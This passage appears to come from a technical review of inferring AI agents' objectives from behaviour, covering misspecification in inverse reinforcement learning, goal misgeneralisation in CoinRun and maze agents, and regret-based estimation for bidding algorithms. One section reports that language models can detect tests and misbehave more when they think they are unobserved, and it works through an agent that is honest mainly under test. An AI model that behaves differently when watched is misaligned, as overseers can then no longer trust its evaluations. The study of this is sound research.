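An AI agent's training history can support an assumption about how it plans. In 1,000 training corridors with the coin on the right, the agent went right 881 times, whereas an agent that wanted the coin but always chose the wrong direction would have gone left every time. The training data do not rule out an agent that wants the coin but chooses the wrong direction only when the coin is on the left. To rule that out, the analyst must also assume that the agent plans the same way in similar corridors.

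Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that assuming an agent plans consistently across tasks is not enough to identify its reward. An agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises its negative behave identically, and both can plan consistently. They therefore tried adding a further assumption, either that the agent is close to optimal or that the analyst knows its reward in some of the tasks.

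The simulated agents moved around small grids with various biases, such as short planning horizons or overconfidence about where a move would lead. When the rewards for some tasks were known, the researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the agent's choices in those tasks. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's choices in the remaining tasks.

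Learning the planner could give better estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it, so an exact model that was slightly wrong often gave better estimates than a learned one.

Known rewards are easier to obtain for AI agents than for people, because an analyst can train agents of the same design on chosen rewards and record their mistakes. The estimate then relies on the original agent making the same kinds of mistakes.

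### Which errors each model tolerates

No behavioural model is exactly right, so analysts need to know how wrong one can be before the inferred reward misleads. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) derives exact conditions for three common models. Suppose an agent with reward $R^*$ follows the behavioural model $g$, but the analyst assumes $f$. With unlimited data, the analyst infers some reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The assumed model is robust to this error if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that the analyst would infer an equivalent reward if the agent did follow $f$, and that $g$ never produces a policy that $f$ could not produce.

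"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same best policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order, which is a stronger condition.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Softmax | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong precision only |
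| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Under the maximum causal entropy model, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability at each step. Such an agent may often take an action that doesn't maximise its reward, because that action keeps more options open. An analyst who applies the plain softmax model to this agent can therefore misidentify even the best policies.

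The softmax model tolerates a wrong precision only if the agent's true precision is the same in every state. Suppose an agent gains 1 from the better option in each of two rooms, but has a precision of 1 in the first room and 3 in the second. An analyst who assumes a precision of 1 throughout will correctly identify the better option in each room, but will wrongly conclude that the agent cares three times as much about the second room.

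Systematic biases cause worse problems than noise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with known rewards and biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control. When they treated a biased agent as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be less accurate than a guess made without any data. Assuming the right type of bias gave better results than assuming noise, even when the bias's parameters were inaccurate.

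Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the analyst models it correctly. In one driving example, a far-sighted driver takes the same route whether it prefers high or low speeds. A short-sighted one begins to overtake on the right only if it prefers high speeds, so the analyst can infer its preference from this mistake.

### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

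Under all three models, recovering exactly the right policies requires the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed.

Error here is the distance between rewards that the previous section described. It is about 0.5 for unrelated rewards and reaches 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, the analyst cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This theorem covers every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and every environment where actions have some effect.

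Suppose the delivery robot's real discount factor is 0.89 and the analyst assumes 0.9. A delivery upstairs is worth 2, so the lift is worth $0.89 \times 2 = 1.78$ to the robot. Under the analyst's assumption, one reward that fits the robot's behaviour gives −90.02 for entering the lift and 102 for delivering upstairs, because $-90.02 + 0.9 \times 102 = 1.78$. At the real discount factor, that reward makes the lift worth only $-90.02 + 0.89 \times 102 = 0.76$, which is less than the desk, although the robot usually takes the lift.

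Like the earlier example of a slightly changed building, this is a worst case that needs two huge rewards. If the analyst assumes only deliveries count, the estimate is 1.98 instead of 2. Skalse and Abate had already noted that the problem disappears if each candidate rewards only a single transition, because the discount factor then does not affect which policies are best.

A second theorem gives the same result for transition probabilities, even if the assumed ones are wrong for only one action in one state. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid, on which an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function pays 1 for each of those moves, and another pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, but if the agent never slips, going right earns 1 under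 the first and −1 under the second. An analyst who is wrong about whether the grid is slippery could therefore infer nearly the opposite of the agent's objective.

Small errors in measuring the observed policy can also mislead the inference. Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous behavioural model, including the softmax, two almost identical policies can come from rewards with very different rankings. The clearest case is an agent that is nearly indifferent between all its options. If it goes right 50.1 per cent of the time, a tiny error in measuring that frequency can reverse its apparent preference.

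### Missing information and long plans

Many errors come from something about the agent's situation that the analyst didn't know. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes that people know everything relevant, it implies that the person wanted the walk. In another example, someone keeps forgetting and resetting a password, and the program infers that they like resetting passwords. A software agent that keeps opening an empty folder could mislead an analyst in the same way if the analyst knows that a file has moved and the agent doesn't.

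Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the reward shrinks slightly with each day she waits. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

The first of two models fitted to Alice's choices assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had put off the task for six days, this model gave a very high probability that the task was worth less to her than the work it took. When she finally did it, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, under which people give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards and so keep postponing. It never gave a high probability that Alice did not care about the task.

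Long plans make this kind of error hard to detect. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. If it assigns boring work a probability of 99 per cent each day, its log-likelihood is −5.6. A model with the right goal but minor errors elsewhere has a lower likelihood if the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the person's actions is below about 94.6 per cent. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying special attention to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here means the prediction for day 100.

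### Means mistaken for ends

Believing that a person enjoys boring work confuses a means with an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a standard way of learning rewards produces this confusion. People choose between short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes that they compare only the rewards within each stretch. In the paper's model, people also consider where each stretch leaves them. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant.

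The consequences of assuming the wrong model can be seen in an environment with three states: a waiting area, an intermediate state and a goal. The agent can stay in the intermediate state or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the waiting area. The reward at the goal is 20, and the agent has a one in 15 chance of leaving the waiting area at each step.

| | Waiting area | Intermediate state | Goal | Average per step, going round | Average per step, staying in the intermediate state |
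|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.1 | 16.8 |

An agent trained on the learned reward would stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect when the goal's reward is large enough and the agent rarely gets out of the waiting area.

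The learned reward results from the most extreme form of discount error, in which the analyst assumes that a far-sighted agent ignores the future. The same error could occur with an AI agent that collects keys to open doors. An analyst who assumed the agent was short-sighted would conclude that it values keys. The developer could test this by leaving the doors open and checking whether the agent still collects keys.

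### Agents that recognise a test

Some agents may behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. An estimate based on tests then describes the policy the agent follows under test, however many tests the developer runs. Researchers have found that leading language models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In some experiments, changing how strongly a model suspected a test changed how often it misbehaved.

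Suppose an agent reports its errors honestly 95 per cent of the time when it believes it is being tested, and 60 per cent of the time otherwise. It believes this in 80 per cent of the developer's tests and 10 per cent of ordinary cases. It will report honestly in 88 per cent of tests but about 64 per cent of ordinary cases. At a precision of 1, the developer would estimate that honesty is worth 2.0 to the agent in tests and 0.6 in ordinary cases.

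A single objective, such as passing tests, may still explain both figures, because it gives the agent a reason to be honest in only one of the settings. To check for this objective, the developer has to include "pass the test" among the candidate objectives and vary the cues that suggest a test while keeping everything else the same. Records of ordinary use also help because they show the behaviour the developer wants to predict.

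### Defences

The simplest protection against having only false candidates is to add a model that represents "none of these". Random stepping is a poor choice because it fits regular behaviour worse than almost any candidate does. A better choice is a model that gives each kind of situation its own choice probabilities, without assuming an objective. In the lamp example, the analyst could estimate one probability of going right when the lamp is on the right and another when it is on the left. Averaged over all values of both probabilities, this model has a log-likelihood of −7.7, far better than B's −61.1.

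With enough data, a flexible model like this will beat almost every simple candidate, because simple candidates are rarely exactly right. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than whether one exists. B achieves only 12 per cent of the possible improvement over random guessing, so it leaves most of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

Residual checks compare a model's predictions with the agent's behaviour in each kind of situation. B predicts that 70 per cent of steps will go right wherever the lamp stands, but the agent goes right every time with the lamp in one position and never with it in the other. This check works only if somebody recorded the lamp's position. If nobody did, the developer can restore the agent to its starting condition and rerun the same corridors. Under B, the steps to the left are random slips, so some of them should change on the rerun. If the agent repeats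 every one, the developer knows that something in those corridors causes them and can look for it.

When every choice involves the same delay, a model with the wrong discount factor fits perfectly, so the analyst cannot detect the error by checking residuals. The analyst can instead vary the delay and estimate the discount factor together with the reward. With a delay of two steps, the agent takes the immediate reward 97 per cent of the time, whereas a discount factor of 0.9 predicts 80 per cent. The agent's choices imply that the delayed reward has a discounted value of 0.8 after one step and 0.32 after two. If the agent discounts at a constant rate, only a discount factor of 0.4 and a reward of 2 produce both values. The analyst could test that assumption with a third delay.

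Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, tested joint estimation on people, using preferences that the researchers had set themselves. Participants played 24 small games for points. For the analysis, the researchers divided each payoff into some units of a good, each with the same hidden value, and a payment. They then fitted that value and the players' mistakes together under several behavioural models. (The Preference-Behavior Model, which a later section discusses, also estimates the two together.)

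| Assumed behaviour | Average error, hidden value of 5 | Hidden value of 20 | Hidden value of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect responses to the other players | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| Softmax responses | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Softmax responses, plus some players who choose at random | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Several depths of reasoning, with simple rules for the shallowest players | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Adding random players made the softmax model more flexible but its estimates much worse. The best model instead assumed that unsophisticated players follow simple rules, such as choosing the action with the highest possible payoff, so their choices also carry information about what they value. The payments fixed the scale, and without them the estimates were wrong by up to a factor of ten.

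Analysts of AI agents rarely know the true value, but they can still report how much their estimate changes between behavioural models. For the agent that chooses between 1 now and an unknown reward one step later, the estimated reward is 0.8 divided by the assumed discount factor, which gives 2 at a discount factor of 0.4, 1.33 at 0.6 and 0.89 at 0.9. The agent values the later reward more than the immediate one only if its discount factor is below 0.8. Letting it choose between the two rewards with no delay on either would show which it values more.

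## What has it shown about reinforcement learning agents?

Most of the agents in the previous sections were invented, or simulated with a known objective. Researchers have also applied parts of structural estimation to agents that learned their behaviour in training, so nobody can look up their objectives. The best-known cases are agents that learned the wrong objective.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the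 level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

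To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels where it could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. An analyst who inferred the objective from the critic would therefore have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

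Langosco and colleagues relate these failures to the identification problem. Following Amin and Singh, they distinguish rewards that no experiment could separate, such as rescaled versions of one reward, from rewards that lead to different behaviour only in situations the agent hasn't met. CoinRun and the invented corridor with the coin are examples of the second kind. The ambiguity also affects training, because the training levels give the agent no reason to learn one objective rather than the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

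When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents went for it much more often. If an analyst trains a new agent on the candidate objective "reach the coin" without moving the coin during training, that agent will probably run to the right as well, which would make the comparison useless.

The same paper defines goal misgeneralisation with likelihoods. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment, yet its path is more probable under some goal than under a set of reflex rules, as in the agents-and-devices method of Orseau and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues computed these likelihoods for paths on a 20 by 20 grid, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. Paths that led to the goal's old position had a log-likelihood of −14.1 under the goal description and −30 under the reflex description. Mostly random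 paths had a higher log-likelihood under the reflex description, at −69 against −72. The researchers scripted these paths themselves and did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun agents. They note that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Agents with more than one goal

A list of candidate objectives can also fail because the agent switches between them. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put one of these agents in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

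Mini and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. This is the softmax rule for two options whose difference in value is a weighted sum of features. The features were the distance from the cheese to the corner and two measures of the distance from the agent's decision point to the cheese. The regression was right in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes, whereas always predicting the cheese would have been right in 71.4 per cent.

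The agent responded to the straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the number of steps, even after the researchers controlled for the latter. This counts against a simple account in which the agent discounts a reward for cheese and a reward for the corner, because such an agent would respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

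They also found 11 channels in the network that track the cheese's position. Replacing these channels' activity with activity recorded while the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the recording came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. So at least one of the goals inferred from behaviour has a counterpart inside the network.

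### One score per object

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger experiment on how training shapes preferences. Their agents searched small mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and each step that did not reach it subtracted 0.1. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a further object. This produced 108 agents for the first analysis. Adding agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze brought the total to 298.

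Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any. An agent trained on red crosses had never had to choose between a blue cross and a red diamond, so it might have behaved erratically.

For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs with a softmax rule. On the remaining pairs, the scores predicted which object the agent reached more often with 89.73 per cent accuracy. This is an average over all the agents, but it leaves out the pairs that are hardest to predict, in which the two objects were within 10 percentage points of each other.

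The scores show that an agent trained on red crosses had learned to strongly prefer crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had little preference for diamonds. Shape mattered more than colour on average, but not always. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 runs.

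These scores are static in that Brown and Young did not work out the best route through the maze for an agent with a given objective. A score summarises how often the agent reached an object across many random mazes, so it depends on both what the agent values and what it can recognise. For example, black objects had the weakest influence on preferences, but the agents may have had trouble seeing them because the maze walls are also black.

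### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. An object's features $\phi$ are a list of ten zeros and ones that record its colour and shape. Its value is

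$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the saliency matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects others. When the agent faces objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that it reaches $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither object. To simulate a training stage with goal $g$ and no other object, the method adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase

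$$J = P(g) + \tau\, h(P(g)), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The term $h$ is a bonus for unpredictability, and it stops the value of the goal from growing forever. Since $P(g) = e^{v_g}/(1 + e^{v_g})$, the slope of $J$ with respect to $P(g)$ is $1 - \tau v_g$. Training therefore stops changing $w$ when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The result is the smallest change in $w$ that gives the goal this value:

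$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi_g$$

A later stage starts from the final $w$ of the earlier one. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, $1/\tau$ is 1.43. An agent trained only on red crosses values a blue cross at 0.57 and a red diamond at −0.94. If offered both, the agent should reach the blue cross 56 per cent of the time, the red diamond 12 per cent and neither 32 per cent.

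If the agent trains on red diamonds first, it already values red crosses at −0.04 before it trains on them, compared with −1.38 for an untrained agent, because it has learned to value red. Training on red crosses then changes $w$ only about half as much, and the blue cross ends up at −0.79 instead of 0.57. The real agents trained on red diamonds and then red crosses also valued crosses far less than those trained on red crosses alone.

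The whole model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted outcomes:

| Model | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Uses only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Uses both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
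| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The full model achieves nearly four fifths of the improvement possible with one score per object. It also passes a test of the kind Lucas had in mind, which is whether its parameters still fit when the training regime changes. Brown and Young fitted the parameters only to agents with one training stage, then tested the model on agents with two. The divergence for the two-stage agents was 0.185, about half that of the equal-odds guess.

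The model is weaker at predicting the effects of training order. When two goals share a feature, swapping the stages can change an agent's preferences considerably, yet the version that ignores order does almost as well as the full model. Some of the model's success also comes from predicting how often agents reach neither object. It picks the preferred object in 88 per cent of pairs when that outcome is included, but in 79 per cent when Brown and Young leave it out. They trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one training algorithm, so the fitted saliencies may not apply to other designs.

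### Comparing agents with solved strategies

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) come closer to the full procedure of structural estimation, because they work out what each candidate would do in every situation. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to guess a hidden answer. Before guessing, the transformer can consult tools with known error rates, but each call reduces the reward for a correct guess. They call this setting, in which an agent's actions determine what it learns next, "Agentic In-Context Learning". The task is small enough for a computer to find the best plan exactly.

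There were four candidate strategies:

- The full planner considers all the calls it might make later, and maximises the expected final reward.
- The one-step planner compares guessing now with guessing after one more call.
- The uncertainty reducer chooses the tool that should reduce its uncertainty most for the cost.
- The fixed plan chooses a whole sequence of tools before seeing any results.

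The researchers varied the training reward across three groups of agents and trained a fourth to imitate the full planner. The first group earned a reward only for the final guess. The second earned a progress reward for how much each call immediately helped. The third also received intermediate rewards, but these came from potential shaping, with small disturbances that left the best actions unchanged.

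Before testing any agent, Wu and colleagues selected 4,096 situations in which the candidates disagree. In each, they compared the agent's action probabilities with each candidate's, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training | Full planner | One-step planner | Uncertainty reducer | Fixed plan |
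|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 0.043 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| Progress reward | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Shaped reward | 0.046 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |
| Imitation | 0.018 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

In 1,024 situations where the full planner and the one-step planner clearly prefer different actions, agents trained on the final reward agreed with the full planner 89 per cent of the time. Agents trained on the progress reward agreed with the one-step planner 86 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues also gradually changed the progress reward so that each call received more credit for progress made later. The agents switched from resembling the one-step planner to resembling the full planner at about the same point as the best actions under the reward did.

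As the theory of potential shaping predicts, agents trained on the final reward and on the shaped reward were almost impossible to tell apart by their choices. The one-step planner's choices are ambiguous too. Its objective is a correct final guess, but it looks only one call ahead, while the progress reward favours immediate improvement. In one version of the experiment, the two have exactly the same best actions. The comparison therefore can't separate a trained agent's planner from its reward, because the same choices could come from short-sighted pursuit of the final answer or from pursuit of immediate progress alone.

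Structural estimation can show that an agent does not respond to later opportunities. Wu and colleagues raised the number of remaining calls from two to four without changing the evidence or the actions available at that moment. This shifted the action probabilities of agents trained on the final reward by 0.187, close to the full planner's 0.204, but shifted those of agents trained on the progress reward by only 0.021. Both groups' networks contained similarly accurate estimates of the hidden answer, so the difference is probably in how the agents choose actions rather than in their beliefs about the answer.

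Measuring distance instead of likelihood has an advantage here. Wu and colleagues could read each agent's exact action probabilities, so they had no sampling error from a limited number of observed choices. Distance also works for candidates that never make mistakes. The uncertainty reducer always picks the same tool in a given situation, so a single different choice by the agent would reduce the reducer's likelihood to zero.

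The researchers fixed the precision of the two planners' softmax rule at 50 instead of fitting it, so part of each distance may reflect how reliably an agent chooses rather than what it pursues. The ranking also depends on which candidates are included, as in any such comparison. When the researchers added a planner that looks two calls ahead, it came second for the agents trained on the final reward, at a distance of 0.081. The full planner was still the nearest candidate, but its lead over the runner-up fell from 0.139 to 0.038.

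Wu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English. The model again behaved most like the full planner when trained on the final reward and most like the one-step planner when trained on the progress reward. Rewording the descriptions did not change this. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions, the model no longer behaved like either planner, which suggests that it had relied on what the descriptions meant.

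### Recovering a planted reward

The most direct test of the method is to give an agent a known reward and try to recover it from the agent's behaviour. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues did this with maximum likelihood in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), for a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A firefly flashes somewhere on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to that spot and stop. The agent can't see its own position and has to estimate it from the apparent motion of the ground.

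The unknown parameters describe both the agent's reward and its beliefs about how the world works, which may be false. Instead of training a separate agent for each combination of parameters, the researchers trained one network that takes the parameters as an input and approximates the best policy for every combination. The fitting procedure then has two repeated steps:

1. Simulate what the agent might have seen and believed along each recorded path, using the current parameter estimates.
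2. Adjust the parameters to make the recorded actions, and those simulated observations, more probable.

From 500 paths of about 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates closely matched the planted values. This study follows the method more completely than the others in this section, because it approximately solves for the best policy under every candidate and compares likelihoods. But the target agent was rational according to the model being fitted, so the test shows only that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. It does not show how the procedure would handle an agent like the maze-solver that switches between cheese and corner.

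A recovered reward can also fit the policy well and still contain errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) starts from an exactly optimal policy on a 16 by 16 grid rather than from a trained agent. The recovered reward gave the same best action as the true reward on 94 per cent of squares, but the cosine similarity between the two rewards was 0.85. A perfect match up to scale would score 1, and a random reward would score about 0.

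So far, researchers have recovered objectives in small worlds, by choosing from a short list of candidates or estimating a few parameters. Larger environments are harder. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) reports that no inverse reinforcement learning method had reached human level on Atari games. The paper's own method came close to expert play in Catcher, a simple game, but scored only some points in the racing game Enduro.

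Later methods do better, but their tests measure how useful the learned reward is for training new agents. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) learns a reward from recordings of agents partly trained on the true reward in six Atari games. The researchers had to hide the on-screen score because the learned reward could otherwise depend mostly on reading it. They then trained new agents on the learned reward and checked how well those agents played.

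*GRACE* (2025) has a language model write its estimate of the reward as computer code, then trains agents on that code to move four simulated bodies. With one of the two language models tested, these agents averaged 6,085 points with a four-legged body, compared with 6,239 for agents trained on the true reward. With a humanoid body, they averaged 5,921, compared with 6,455.

Such scores show that the recovered reward is useful for training, but not that it describes the original agent. In CoinRun's training levels, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would do just as well as the true reward.

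## How are objectives inferred from agents that are still learning?

The agents in the previous section had finished training before anyone tested them, so each followed a fixed policy. But bidding and pricing algorithms often keep learning while in use. An advertiser's program may change its bids several times an hour, and many of those bids are experiments. An analyst who treats every bid as the program's best choice will misjudge its objective.

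Other agents make this harder, because the best bid in an auction depends on what rivals bid. Economists usually assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best response to everyone else's, and then work out which value would make each observed bid optimal. But software agents may not reach an equilibrium. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. Many learning algorithms do satisfy a weaker assumption, that the agent has low regret.

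### Low regret

Regret is the amount per round that an agent lost by not taking the best single action every time, where we pick that action in hindsight. If action $a$ would have earned $u_t(a)$ in round $t$, and the agent actually took action $a_t$, its regret after $n$ rounds is

$$\max_a\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\big)$$

Computer scientists have designed many algorithms whose regret shrinks towards zero whatever the other agents do. One of them, exponential weights, applies a softmax rule to the total that each action would have earned so far. According to Hartline's review, with $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$, its expected regret per round after $n$ rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. For ten possible bids and payoffs of up to 3 dollars, the bound is about 9 cents a round after 10,000 rounds and about 1 cent after a million.

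An analyst who assumes low regret does not need to know which algorithm the agent uses or what it believes about its rivals. Agents in a stable equilibrium also have low regret, so the assumption covers the case economists usually study. Because it is weaker than assuming equilibrium, it usually gives a range of possible values instead of a single one.

### The rationalisable set

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) worked out this range in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*. Suppose a win is worth $v$ to a bidding agent. Its average payoff per round is $v$ times the share of rounds it wins, minus its average payment. The analyst takes some fixed alternative bid and replays the recorded auctions with it, leaving the rivals' bids as they were. Call the resulting change in the share of wins $\Delta P$ and the change in the average payment $\Delta C$. The alternative would have raised the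 agent's payoff by $v\,\Delta P - \Delta C$. If the agent's regret is at most $r$, no alternative can have raised it by more than $r$, so for every alternative bid

$$v\,\Delta P \le \Delta C + r$$

Suppose a higher bid would have won 0.1 more auctions per round and cost 0.30 dollars more. Then $0.1v \le 0.30 + r$, so the value $v$ is at most $3 + 10r$. Suppose a lower bid would have won 0.2 fewer auctions per round and cost 0.40 dollars less. Then $-0.2v \le -0.40 + r$, so the value is at least $2 - 5r$. At zero regret, a win is worth between 2 and 3 dollars to the agent. If regret could be as high as 10 cents a round, the range widens to between 1.50 and 4 dollars.

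Nekipelov and colleagues define the rationalisable set as all pairs of $v$ and $r$ that satisfy every such inequality. The set is convex because each alternative bid adds only a straight boundary. A computer can find the range of $v$ for any $r$ by checking the alternative bids one at a time.

The inequality also explains why equilibrium methods, which assume zero regret, can give a single value. Suppose a slightly higher bid would have won 0.01 more and cost 0.025 more, and a slightly lower one would have won 0.01 less and cost 0.024 less. With zero regret, these alternatives put the value between 2.40 and 2.50 dollars, and even closer bids would narrow the range further. With a regret of just 1 cent, they allow anything from 1.40 to 3.50 dollars. Larger changes in the bid then give the tighter limits, 1.95 to 3.10 dollars. An analyst who wrongly assumes zero regret will therefore report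 far more precision than the data support.

Sometimes no value fits at zero regret. If the lower bid in the first example would have saved 0.80 instead of 0.40, the value would have to be at least $4 - 5r$ and at most $3 + 10r$. The smallest regret that satisfies both is about 7 cents a round, and at that regret only a value of 3.67 dollars fits. The analyst can use the value with the smallest regret as a single best guess, although this favours the explanation in which the agent has learned as well as possible.

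### Search advertising

Nekipelov and colleagues used this guess to study advertisers on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They studied one week of data from nine accounts in the same industry, all of which changed their bids often and so probably used software. Each account had many listings (ads with their own bids), and the researchers estimated a value per click for each one. They measured regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

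In a typical account, about 30 per cent of listings had a smallest regret of practically zero or less. (Regret can be negative, since an agent that changes its bid at the right times can beat every fixed bid.) For the other 70 per cent, the smallest regret was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the agent having settled on a bid for some listings while still learning for others. The average bid was about 60 per cent of the inferred value, and the agent tended to bid a slightly smaller share on listings with higher regret.

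Nobody knew what a click was worth to these advertisers, so the study cannot show that the inferred values are right. High regret could also mean that a listing's value changed during the week, or that the advertiser wanted something other than profit. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that a change in value explains why bids on a few listings seemed to be higher than a click was worth.

In an experiment, researchers can assign the values and then check the estimates against them. Noam Nisan and Gali Noti did this with people bidding in a simulated ad auction. The regret-based estimates were at least as accurate as those that assumed equilibrium. However, the assumption of low regret fit people with high assigned values, who kept their regret low, better than those with low values, who bid too much.

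*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) proposed a refinement that assumes players choose lower-regret actions more often, as in a softmax rule. It gave more accurate estimates than assuming equilibrium or using the smallest-regret method on the auction data and on an older set of two-player games. Both datasets came from people, whose mistakes may differ from those of a bidding program.

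### Prices for used smartphones

*Estimation of Games under No Regret: Structural Econometrics for AI* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) extends the approach from auctions to repeated games in general. In its main example, sellers set prices, and each seller's cost may change from round to round. The analyst sees only the prices and wants to infer the distribution of costs. To do so, the analyst assumes that, for each level of cost, a seller could not have earned more in the long run by charging one fixed price whenever it had that cost.

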